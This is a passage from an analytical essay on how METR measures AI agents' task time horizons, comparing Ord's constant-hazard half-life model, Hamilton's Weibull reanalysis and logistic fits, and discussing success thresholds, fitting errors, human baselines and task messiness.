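The model also assumes that every minute of human work is equally risky for the agent. Ord mentions exceptions, such as spatial puzzles that people solve quickly but AI systems can't solve, and rote mathematics that takes people a very long time but AI systems almost none. If difficulty varied only within tasks, so that every long task contained a similar mixture of easy and hard minutes, the risks would average out and the success curve would still be close to exponential.

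Variation between tasks matters more. Ord acknowledges in a footnote that averaging over tasks with unequal hazards produces a curve that falls more slowly than an exponential. Difficulty could also change with task length. For instance, planning and coordination might become harder in a large project, making each minute of a long task riskier than a minute of a short one.

In Ord's comparison with radioactive decay, the agent might fail at any moment, so an agent with a one-hour half-life should succeed in about half of its repeated runs of a one-hour task. METR's repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome far more often than that. *AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time* instead interprets the hazard as the share of all possible subtasks that the agent can't yet do. An agent that can do 98 percent of them has about a 50 percent chance of being able to do every subtask in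 a task made up of 34. On this view, success depends mostly on which subtasks a task contains, so the agent would succeed or fail on the same tasks each time. The success rate averaged over many tasks would still fall exponentially with task length.

Reading such a curve as a constant risk within each task therefore requires assuming that a task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of any longer task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

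### Ord's withdrawal of the hypothesis

Ord hedged his main claim from the start, writing that the evidence was "merely suggestive", that the hazard appeared only roughly constant, and that nobody knew whether the model would hold for other kinds of task. He also suggested using the model as a baseline, so that departures from it might show what agents were doing wrong or right.

On 4 February 2026, Ord withdrew his default assumption of a constant hazard. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis of METR's data gave him enough evidence to overturn it, and he now thinks that agents probably have hazards that fall as a task goes on. If so, the half-life model underestimates success on tasks longer than T50 and overestimates it on shorter ones, and the example agent's T99 of 52 seconds is probably too long. The new analysis replaced the exponential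 with a Weibull curve, whose second parameter allows the hazard to rise or fall.

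## The Weibull curve and a falling hazard

The Weibull curve adds one parameter, the shape κ (kappa), to the half-life formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

At t = T50 the exponent is −1 for any κ, so the curve always passes through 50 percent there. Setting κ to 1 gives 2^(−t/T50), which is the half-life model.

The total hazard up to t is ln 2 · (t/T50)^κ, and its rate of change is the hazard:

h(t) = (κ · ln 2 / T50) · (t/T50)^(κ − 1)

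Doubling the task length multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ − 1). With κ = 2 the hazard doubles, as it might for a machine part that wears out. With κ = 1 it stays the same, and with κ = 0.6 it falls by about a quarter. A falling hazard is typical of a batch of parts in which the faulty ones break early and the rest last for years.

Lowering κ while keeping T50 fixed reduces the predicted success rate on tasks shorter than T50 and raises it on longer ones. With κ = 0.6, the success rate is 63 percent on tasks half as long as T50, compared with 71 percent under the half-life model. On tasks four times as long as T50, it is 20 percent instead of 6. In the long run, the success rate still falls faster than the logistic curve's power law, because each doubling of length cuts it by a larger factor than the last.

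The chain of subtasks behind the half-life model can also produce this curve. The chance of completing a chain is exp(−C), where C is the sum of the negative logarithms of each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If every step is equally risky, C grows in proportion to the chain's length. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI has posted online, instead has C grow as a power of length. If that power is below 1, later steps are safer on average than earlier ones, and the success rate follows a Weibull curve with κ below 1.

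### Hamilton's reanalysis

Ord changed his mind because of an analysis in a blog post by Gus Hamilton (2026), which has not been peer reviewed. Hamilton starts from the puzzle that blue whales don't get cancer a thousand times as often as people, even though they have about a thousand times as many cells and live longer. This is probably because large animals have evolved better ways to correct errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether AI agents show anything similar on long tasks.

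Hamilton fitted Weibull and logistic curves to METR's run data for leading models and for the human testers. He published the results on 23 January 2026. After METR released new data that included Claude Opus 4.5, he reran the plots on 3 February, and the findings barely changed.

κ was below 1 for every model and for humans. Hamilton estimated the margins of error with a bootstrap that resampled individual runs. Because runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, this alone would make the margins too narrow, but he reports that resampling whole tasks gave similar results. He also warns that he estimated two correlated parameters from limited data. The estimates are least reliable for early models that failed almost every task, and he considers GPT-2's probably meaningless.

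Hamilton puts κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and at about 0.37 for humans. Ord says the models' values cluster around 0.6. The difference affects predictions for both short and long tasks. An agent with κ = 0.9 and a one-hour T50 has a T99 of 33 seconds and completes 1.1 percent of eight-hour tasks, fairly close to the half-life model. With κ = 0.6 and the same T50, its T99 is three seconds, and it completes 9 percent of eight-hour tasks.

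Hamilton's other parameter, λ, sets the overall level of the hazard. λ falls as models improve, while κ shows no clear trend, which he calls "a bit weird". Progress has therefore stretched the success curve toward longer tasks without changing its shape much. This agrees with METR's earlier finding that T50 and T80 doubled at nearly the same rate.

Hamilton compared the two curves using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favoured the Weibull for seven models and the logistic for seven. Both curves have two parameters, so the penalty for complexity cancels out and the BIC favours the curve that makes the observed results more probable. A combined model of all the agents slightly favoured the logistic. METR's own test on held-out task families didn't distinguish between the two either.

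The logistic slopes in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Hilton's reply to Ord, already contained much of this information. A Weibull curve that agrees with a logistic curve at both T50 and T80 has κ equal to 0.82 times the logistic slope β. Hilton's slopes of 0.71 to 1.13 for language models therefore correspond to κ between 0.58 and 0.92, almost exactly the range Hamilton gives. Some models can have logistic slopes above 1 even though Hamilton found κ below 1 for all of them, because the slope has to exceed 1.22 before the matching κ exceeds 1.

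### Why Ord changed his mind

The half-life model is a special case of the Weibull curve, so the Weibull can never fit worse. Ord therefore did not treat its better fit as decisive. He was convinced because κ was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model.

That consistency is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the agents attempted the same tasks and the analysis used the same human times for all of them. A flaw in those times would push every κ in the same direction. Random errors, for example, lower κ, just as they flatten a logistic slope.

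In its March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) tried to remove this effect. It added extra random errors to the human times, measured how the horizons shifted, and extrapolated back to times without errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected Weibull fit has a T50 of 6 hours 49 minutes and a T80 of 1 hour 14 minutes. METR's percentages imply that the uncorrected values were about 11.2 hours and 68 minutes. Under a Weibull curve, T80 equals T50 · 0.322^(1/κ), so the correction raises κ from about 0.5 to about 0.66. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, timing errors account for only part of this agent's departure from a constant hazard.

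Hamilton takes the result to mean that agents "get better over time" as they work, and Ord makes a similar claim in a post. But κ comes from comparing different tasks, and Zhao argues that a value below 1 does not show a falling hazard within any one task.

Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent T50 but only an average T80. A low κ produces such a gap. With METR's T50 of 4 hours 49 minutes, κ = 0.6 would put T80 at about 44 minutes, while the human value of 0.37 would put it at about 13 minutes. After seeing Hamilton's preliminary results, Ord was "quite sure" that Opus 4.5 would have a more human-like κ, but its κ was similar to other agents' and its λ to humans'.

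Ord suspects that the results for any individual model are too noisy. This is plausible, because METR (2026) gave a very wide interval for the model's T50 in January. A few long tasks could greatly change the apparent gap between T50 and T80.

### The human success curve

Ord had noticed the difference between people and agents before Hamilton measured it. His 2025 paper notes that, on METR's graph, the human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 25 percent at three hours, about 6 percent at six and about 0.4 percent at twelve. But at twelve hours, it was still above 20 percent.

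A Weibull curve with Hamilton's κ of 0.37 and a T50 of an hour and a half reproduces this, giving 41 percent at three hours, 31 percent at six and 22 percent at twelve. A logistic curve is similarly flat. Hilton's table lists a logistic slope of 0.56 for humans, lower than for any model in it, which gives 24 percent at twelve hours.

Ord and Hamilton both suggest that people may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes. Hamilton suggests that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an agent keeps making random errors throughout. In his February update, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had an overall hazard similar to humans', but κ still differed. He took this difference as a sign that people still correct errors better, if the Weibull curve is the right model. Ord wrote in 2025 that a real difference in shape would point to "a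 notable inefficiency in the current AI paradigm".

The human curve could also be flat because it combines people of different ability, as Ord pointed out in the same paper. Suppose half the testers had a half-life of 27 minutes and the rest had one of ten hours. Each tester would have a constant hazard, but the group's success rate would be 50 percent at an hour and a half, 41 percent at three hours, 33 percent at six and 22 percent at twelve. These rates are all within two percentage points of the Weibull curve. Almost none of the weaker testers would finish the long tasks, so the success rate on those tasks would depend on the stronger ones, and the hazard would appear to fall even though no tester gets better at correcting errors. METR fits a separate curve for each agent, so differences in ability between agents can't flatten an agent's curve.

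Real testers may differ by less than the factor of 22 that separates the two groups in the example. But the human data have other problems, because METR collected them to time tasks rather than to measure how often people succeed. Kwa and colleagues report that 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and that the payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task and would have expected their horizon to be about that long. Kwa and colleagues call the measured horizon of an hour and a half "artificially low" and caution against comparing it directly with the models' horizons.

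It is harder to say how giving up affected the shape of the curve. If a fixed share of people gave up on tasks of every length, the curve would be flatter than skill alone would make it. If people gave up mostly on long tasks, it would be steeper. The way METR assigns task lengths probably makes the curve flatter, because when only the fastest person finishes a difficult task, METR records the task as short and counts everyone else's failures as failures on a short task.

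With κ = 0.37, the human fit implies that people would complete 95 percent of five-second tasks, which agrees well with their record on the SWAA questions, where 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. But it also implies that their T99 would be 0.06 seconds, which is too short to read a question. Of two workers with the same T50, the one with the lower κ does better on very long tasks but worse on very short ones.

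### The example agent under three curves

The example agent has a T50 of 60 minutes and, under the logistic curve, a T80 of 15 minutes. A Weibull curve through the same two points must satisfy 2^(−(15/60)^κ) = 0.8, which gives κ = 0.82. The half-life model has only one parameter, so it cannot match both points.

| | Half-life (κ = 1) | Weibull (κ = 0.82) | Logistic (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T99.9 | 5.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
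| T99 | 52 seconds | 20 seconds | 36 seconds |
| T80 | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Success at 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 2 hours | 25% | 29% | 33% |
| Success at 4 hours | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| Success at 8 hours | 0.4% | 2.2% | 11% |
| Success at 16 hours | 0.0015% | 0.12% | 5.9% |
| Success at 40 hours | about 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 1.4 million | 2.4% |

The Weibull and logistic curves agree exactly at 15 minutes and one hour, and differ by only four percentage points at two hours. But at eight hours, the logistic success rate is five times the Weibull rate, and at 16 hours it is almost 50 times as high.

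Between one hour and eight hours, the Weibull hazard falls from 0.94 to 0.65 percent per minute, while the logistic hazard falls from 0.83 to 0.19 percent per minute. Only the logistic hazard falls fast enough to leave the agent a reasonable chance on a task that takes a working day or more.

On long tasks, the Weibull success rate lies between those of the other two curves, but on very short tasks it is the lowest. Its failure rate on very short tasks is close to 0.69 · (t/T50)^0.82, which shrinks more slowly than the other curves' failure rates as tasks get shorter. Under the Weibull curve, tasks must therefore be shorter than under the other two for the agent to reach a 99 percent success rate.

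### The size of the difference at 99 percent

For the example agent, T99 under the Weibull curve is a little over half its value under the logistic. The published differences are much larger. Ord writes that the Weibull T99 is one-twentieth of the logistic one. Hamilton writes, in a single sentence, that the Weibull horizon is ten times shorter than the logistic one at 99.9 percent success and 100 times shorter at 99.9 percent. One of the two percentages is presumably a misprint.

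The ratio depends on the fitted shapes. If both curves have the same T50, then

T99 (Weibull) / T99 (logistic) = 0.0145^(1/κ) · 99^(1/β)

For the example agent, with κ = 0.82 and β = 1, this ratio is 0.56. With κ lowered to 0.6 and β still at 1, the ratio is about 1/12. But those two curves already differ at 80 percent, where the Weibull horizon is nine minutes and the logistic horizon is 15. A logistic curve with the same T50 and T80 as the κ = 0.6 Weibull curve has a slope of 0.73, which gives a ratio of 0.45.

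If two curves agree at both T50 and T80, a ratio of one-twentieth would require a slope of about 0.2, far flatter than any in Hilton's table. Ord's figure must therefore come from fits that already differ at 50 or 80 percent, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose curves agree at both points.

In METR's fits for Claude Opus 4.6, before the correction for timing errors, the logistic curve has a T50 of 12 hours and a T80 of about 70 minutes, close to the Weibull values of 11.2 hours and 68 minutes. The curves differ more when extrapolated to T99, which is about 19 seconds under the logistic and 8 seconds under the Weibull, a ratio of about 0.4. For a task that takes a working month of 167 hours, the agent's predicted chance of success is 17 percent under the logistic and 7 percent under the Weibull.

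Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he says the data don't show which curve is right and calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton also finds the Weibull more natural. He objects that the logistic implies that systems almost never fail on easy tasks, when even the best ones make occasional random errors.

This objection applies to the Weibull too, since its predicted chance of failure also shrinks to zero as tasks get shorter, though more slowly. Modeling a minimum error rate would require an extra factor, like the 0.995 in one of METR's alternative fits. An agent with that ceiling would have no T99.9, because it could not reach 99.9 percent success on tasks of any length.

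## How threshold and slope change the reported horizon

An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its success curve falls to a chosen success rate, so the horizon depends on the rate chosen. The same logistic fit gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of nearly five hours at a lower success rate and 27 minutes at a higher one.

On the logistic curve, the horizon at success rate p is

Tp = T50 · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

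At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the slope does not affect the horizon. The slope's effect grows as the threshold moves away from 50 percent.

| Slope β | T80/T50 | T80 if T50 is 1 hour | T99 if T50 is 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 6 minutes | 1.7 seconds |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 11 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 19 minutes | 78 seconds |

Halving the slope from 1.2 to 0.6 cuts T80 by a factor of about three and T99 by a factor of 46, but leaves T50 unchanged.

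Changing the success threshold can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A has a T50 of four hours and a slope of 0.6, and agent B has a T50 of two hours and a slope of 1.2.

| Threshold | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 2.6 minutes |

Agent A leads by a factor of two at 50 percent and trails at 80. The two curves cross at one hour, where both agents succeed 70 percent of the time. On a plot of log odds against log time each curve is a straight line, so two agents with different slopes always cross exactly once, at

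ln t = (βA · ln TA − βB · ln TB) / (βA − βB)

where TA and TB are the two T50s. Someone with a backlog of half-hour jobs should prefer agent B, and someone with day-long jobs should prefer A, provided a success rate of 40 percent on an eight-hour task is of any use to them.

### Measured pairs

In late 2025, the ranking of two models depended on the threshold. METR put the T50 of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes on its original suite. A month later it added Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, the highest T50 it had published. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a T80 of only 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, about the same as for older models. Codex-Max had a T80 of 32 minutes.

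Dividing T50 by T80 gives the slope, since β = ln 4 / ln(T50/T80).

| Agent | Suite and date | T50 | T80 | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1.0, November 2025 | 2 h 53 min | 32 min | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0, December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.60 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | TH1.1, May 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.84 |

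The first two rows use the older tasks and an older version of the fitting code, so they can be compared with each other but not with the last two. Kinniment and colleagues have since published measurements on a different mix of tasks.

Using the figures in the first two rows, the curves for Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 cross at about 49 minutes and 74 percent. Opus 4.5 has the longer horizon at thresholds below that percentage, and Codex-Max has the longer one above it. At 99 percent, the logistic formula gives Codex-Max a horizon of 39 seconds and Opus 4.5 a horizon of 7 seconds. Neither lead is secure, because METR's 95 percent interval for Codex-Max's T50, 1 hour 21 minutes to 6 hours 51 minutes, lies mostly inside the even wider interval for Opus 4.5.

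Mythos Preview's slope is an upper bound because its T50 is a lower bound. If the true T50 were 32 hours, the slope would be 0.59, about the same as Opus 4.6's. By contrast, its T80 is about three hours, and the suite has tasks both shorter and longer than that.

### How easy tasks flatten the curve

A flat curve can come from an agent that does unusually well on long tasks or from one that fails some trivial tasks. METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices, by Alexander Barry, gives reasons to suspect the second explanation for Opus 4.6.

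Maximum likelihood fitting penalises confident errors heavily, so a few failures on trivial tasks can flatten the whole curve. The suite has few long tasks to offset this effect.

To measure the effect, Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on every task under 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's record, the fitted T50 fell from 12 hours to 9, while T80 almost doubled to over two hours.

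These figures imply that the slope rose from 0.6 to more than 0.9. The old and new curves cross between five and six hours, at a success rate of roughly 60 percent. Flattening the curve around that point lowers predicted success on shorter tasks, which shortens T80, and raises it on longer tasks, which lengthens T50. On one-minute tasks, the flatter curve predicts a failure rate of 2 percent and the steeper one only about a quarter of a percent, so a few stray failures are enough to determine which curve fits better.

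An agent can gain three hours of T50 by failing easy tasks, which is an awkward property for a capability measure. Of the agents in Barry's note, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop in T50 under this test, probably because its T50 was closest to the edge of the suite's range of task lengths. An agent whose T50 lies well inside that range has plenty of results on both sides of the 50 percent point to keep the estimate stable.

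### The regularisation error

The mistaken β² penalty in METR's earlier fits worked through the same pivot. The code maximised ten times the weighted log-likelihood minus β². Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to keep a model from fitting noise. This one favoured slopes close to zero. A slope of zero would mean that success is unrelated to task length, and nothing about the problem suggests that.

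Flattening the curve raises T50 for strong agents, which succeed on most of the suite, because their curves pivot at a success rate above 50 percent. It lowers T50 for weak agents, which fail most of the suite and have curves that pivot below 50 percent. T80 generally fell for strong and weak agents alike, and Barry found the largest changes in T80 among the earlier models.

METR fixed the error on 3 March by raising the weight on the log-likelihood from 10 to 100,000, so the penalty remains in the code but has no practical effect. For Opus 4.6, the fix lowered T50 from 14 hours 30 minutes, published in February, to 11 hours 59 minutes, and raised T80 from 1 hour 3 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes. The implied slope rose from 0.53 to 0.60. The values for Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max in the table predate the correction, so their slopes are probably a little too low.

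### Other curves and a shared slope

Barry then refitted each agent's results with other methods. Some keep the logistic shape and change one assumption. One of these adds the "reliability ceiling" of 0.995, inspired by research on human reliability that suggests people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. A variant also allows the outcomes of repeated runs of a task to be correlated. Another fit minimises squared error, which penalises surprising failures much less than maximum likelihood does. He also tried Weibull and Cauchy curves and several methods that assume no formula, such as a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

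For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 in T50 and about 2 in T80. The note gives enough figures to work out four of the results:

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | T50 | T80 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic, slope shared by all agents | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

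Most of the alternatives lower T50 for recent models, and many raise T80. Estimates for other models generally changed less than those for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6, the factor of 1.5 is still smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Barry considers that uncertainty the main source of error and often puts it at a factor of two in each direction.

The last row of the table is the best supported. Barry thought that pulling slopes toward zero made no sense but that pulling them toward their average might. He tested this by cross-validation. For each pair of agent and task family, he refitted the agent's curve without its runs on that family, then scored the curve's predictions for those runs. The predictions improved as he pulled harder, and giving every agent the same slope scored best on both squared error and log-likelihood.

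Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison in their October 2026 preprint with 26 models and 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The shared slope did better on 11 of them. Several of the measures score the horizon directly. For T80, the penalty is 0.8 points for a failure on any task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 points for a success on any longer task. The shared slope did worse only on the measure of T50 that counts every task equally.

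The values in the table imply a shared slope of about 0.84, which would make every agent's T80 a little under a fifth of its T50. With a shared slope, the lines on the log-odds plot are parallel, so the agents rank in the same order at every threshold. Assuming a shared slope would therefore remove Codex-Max's lead over Opus 4.5 at 80 percent.

With about 230 tasks, estimating a separate slope for each agent adds more error from noise than it removes by capturing any real differences. Agents may still have different slopes, and one could be unusually unreliable on short tasks without this test detecting it. But the result is a good reason not to read much into one agent's gap between T50 and T80, including the gap in Opus 4.5 that puzzled Ord.

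A shared slope still assumes that log odds fall in a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian's improved curve bends and is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A slight change in the threshold moves the horizon a long way where a curve is flat, so an agent with a 50% chance of success across that range could have a T50 of almost anything from 2 to 30 minutes. Their corrections are largest for GPT-4-era models, while the bent and straight curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents.

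### Why METR uses 50 percent

Half is an arbitrary standard for a worker but a convenient one for a statistician. Suppose METR tried to locate a horizon directly by testing n independent tasks of about the right length. The standard error of ln Tp would be about

1 / (β · √(n · p · (1 − p)))

The success curve is steepest at 50 percent, where p(1 − p) is largest, so at that point a given error in the measured success rate causes the smallest error in the estimated task length. Matching the precision of 100 tasks at 50 percent would take about 156 tasks at 80 percent and 2,500 at 99 percent.

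METR estimates horizons at higher thresholds from the fitted curve, which requires fewer tasks than measuring them directly but depends on knowing the slope. If an agent's slope is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, its T80 is uncertain by a factor of 1.6 and its T99 by a factor of 4.3, even if its T50 is known exactly. The advantage of using 50 percent shrinks once T50 approaches the length of the suite's longest tasks, as it has for the strongest agents, because the slope then affects the estimate of T50 too.

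Users have no reason to prefer the same threshold as the statistician. Someone who can check the agent's work in a tenth of the time it takes to do the task saves time on average at any success rate above 10 percent, assuming they do the task themselves when the agent fails. T80 is too strict for this user. Someone who can't check the work should hand over the task only when the success rate exceeds 1 − 1/L, where an undetected failure costs L times the value of the labour saved. If a failure costs 50 times that value, the success rate must exceed 98 percent, a figure METR itself mentions for some work, so T80 is too generous.

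### The wait for 99 percent

Ord converted higher thresholds into waiting times for the half-life model, and the same conversion works for any curve that keeps its shape as horizons grow. The best agents' T99 reaches a given length log₂(T50/T99) horizon doublings after their T50 does.

| Curve | T50/T99 | Doublings | Wait if horizons double every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 69 | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months |
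| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 99 | 6.6 | 27 months | 46 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1,160 | 10.2 | 41 months | 71 months |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 2,119 | 11.0 | 44 months | 77 months |

A doubling time of seven months is close to the 196 days METR estimates for the period since 2019, and four months is close to the 131 days it estimates for the period since 2023 on the second suite. METR's estimate for the period since 2024 is 89 days, which would shorten the waits to between one and a half and just under three years.

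The steepness of the curve affects the wait more than the choice between a Weibull and a logistic curve does. A logistic curve that agrees with the κ = 0.6 Weibull at both T50 and T80 has a slope of 0.73 and a wait of 9.1 doublings, about one fewer than the Weibull's. Lowering the logistic slope from 1 to 0.6 adds more than four doublings.

With a slope of 0.84 and a doubling time of 131 days, T80 should reach a given length about ten months after T50 does. The dates on METR's page roughly match this. GPT-5, added in August 2025, has a T50 of 3 hours 34 minutes on the second suite, and Mythos Preview, added nine months later in May 2026, has a T80 of just over three hours. The agreement is partly luck, since METR doesn't test every model and its dates depend on when it finishes an evaluation.

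No such check exists for T99. METR expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow a similar trend, because those at 50 and 80 percent do, but a similar growth rate does not determine the size of the gap between T50 and T99. To complete one-hour tasks 99 percent of the time, agents would need a T50 of 69 hours based on the first row of the table, and 1,160 hours, or around seven months of full-time work, based on the third. Developers could also reach that reliability sooner by working on it directly, which would steepen the curve and violate the assumption that its shape stays fixed.

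### Human reliability as the threshold

People also fail more often on longer tasks. The blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed threshold is therefore the wrong test of whether agents have reached human level. The logistic curve for METR's human testers has a T50 of 98 minutes and falls to about 3 percent at one month, so a 50 percent threshold on month-long tasks would require agents to succeed far more often than the testers would. The post proposes using the human success rate at each length as the threshold instead. An agent's horizon is then the length at which its curve crosses the human one, given by the same formula as for agents A and B.

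GPT-5 had a T50 of 137 minutes on the original suite and a slope of about 0.84, compared with 0.56 for the testers. The curves cross at 269 minutes, so GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers only on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours. Horizons defined by this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for T50 over the same period. The post also fits a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and predicts from it that agents will overtake the testers at every task length in September 2026. If people can do 80 percent of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22 percent on METR's curve, the date moves to April 2027.

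When METR published its result for Opus 4.5, the crossing point jumped from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. This happened because the formula divides by the difference between the model's slope and the testers' slope, which were almost the same for Opus 4.5. The post warns against taking the number literally. If Opus 4.5's slope were 0.65 instead of 0.58, the crossing point would be a few thousand hours. METR's correction of the regularisation error changed Opus 4.6's slope by a similar amount.

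The human curve affects the horizon just as much. If people could do half of all 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly below Codex-Max's 39. People could quite possibly perform this well, since METR's testers had, as the author acknowledges, weak incentives to finish long tasks. The author still prefers an imperfect human comparison to a threshold unrelated to human performance, and calls for better data on people.

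A commenter on the post objected that slopes show no steady movement toward the human value. Among 12 OpenAI models, the ratio of T50 to T80 varies between 3.5 and 6.8. The author replied that a regression on METR's own slopes for OpenAI's models finds a trend, with a p-value of about 0.04, though he had himself called the slopes noisy. The commenter also suspected that Opus 4.5's long horizon came from surprisingly poor results on some much shorter tasks.

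The proposal's most serious weakness is that, with human reliability as the threshold, a distortion in the fitted curve can lengthen the horizon by any amount. Barry's test on Opus 4.6 showed that failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses the human curve at a longer task length. Even with a fixed threshold of 50 percent, this distortion added three hours to one agent's horizon.

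Problems with the human data also affect horizons measured at fixed thresholds, because the task lengths come from the same human attempts. In an unreviewed blog post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that accounting for failed human attempts would raise agents' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Doubling times change by less than 10 percent in every variation tried. The analysis could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could change. The human curve would also be flatter, moving every crossing point that depends on it.

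## Length, difficulty and messiness

An agent's success depends on what a task requires, and the time the task takes people has no direct effect on it. If agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, those tasks must tend to have other features that make agents fail. They may have more steps, harder steps or messier conditions, such as unclear goals and missing feedback.

Length, difficulty and messiness can each occur without the other two. Fixing a program with sixty typing errors, each visible only after the previous one is fixed, takes a long time simply because there are many steps. A short mathematical proof may depend on one idea that takes an hour to find. An agent may be able to resolve two contradictory requests from a client with one easy question, but if it misses the contradiction, it will build the wrong thing.

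A success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. Each task might consist of twelve five-minute steps that the agent gets right 94.4 percent of the time, since 0.944 to the twelfth power is about one half. Or the agent might always get eleven of the steps right and fail the twelfth half the time. Or it might be able to do all twelve steps reliably but misread the instructions half the time. The success rate is the same in all three cases, but the remedy would be fewer slips in the first, a new skill in the second and clearer instructions in the third.

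In its original announcement, METR favoured the explanation that agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with single steps. Ord's half-life model is based on the same idea, while Hilton, replying to Ord, assumes that longer tasks contain harder steps.

### Messiness at equal length

Kwa and colleagues tested the third explanation in their 2025 paper. They listed 16 yes-or-no properties that they expected to be common in real work and to affect agents' performance. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has. For example, a task gets a point if an early mistake could permanently lower the agent's score, if the environment changes while the agent does nothing, if the agent has only a limited number of guesses, or if it has no easy way to check an answer before submitting it. Two contractors and a METR researcher labelled the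 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On its page of current measurements, METR also describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work.

To control for length, Kwa and colleagues subtracted the success rate predicted by a task's human time from the observed rate, then plotted the remainder against messiness. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. For an agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1, lengthening a one-hour task to 83 minutes would cause a similar drop, from 50 to 42 percent. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation in the remainder (R² = 0.25), so most of the differences between tasks of equal length have some other source.

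The estimate could be too high or too low. Kwa and colleagues chose properties they already thought were difficult for current models, and they warn that this probably exaggerates the relationship. They expect the relationship to hold less well for models released long before or after the analysis.

Fitting the length curve first has the opposite effect. Messier tasks in the suite tend to be longer, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores, so the fit attributes to length some failures that messiness may have caused. In a simple linear version of the method, the estimated effect of messiness equals the true effect multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between messiness and log human time. A correlation of 0.5 would make the estimate a quarter too small.

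Agents seemed to improve about as much on messy tasks as on clean ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier half. This is some evidence that agents were not improving only on tidy test items, but "messier" here means messier than the average task in a clean suite. Equal gains in percentage points can also be different gains in the odds of success. For example, a rise from 10 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by nine, while a rise from 40 to 80 percent multiplies them by six.

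In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues directly changed the messiness of the paper-search task that had misled o1. They replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and removed the phrase "AR report" from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34 to 50 percent, as it searched more broadly without the misleading phrase.

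The experiment used about a hundred runs. If they were split evenly between the two versions, a gain of 16 points is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the gain could be due to chance. But the success curve predicts a clear fall when human time more than doubles, and success did not fall.

### The same work under a stricter judge

METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work partly because they are scored automatically. Two later METR studies kept the agents' work the same but changed who judged it, so task length can't explain any difference between the two verdicts.

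METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' own tests in 38 percent of its runs, plus or minus 19 points. This roughly matches the model's results on METR's suite, where its horizon was about an hour, so the core logic of real issues seems no harder than that of HCAST tasks of similar length.

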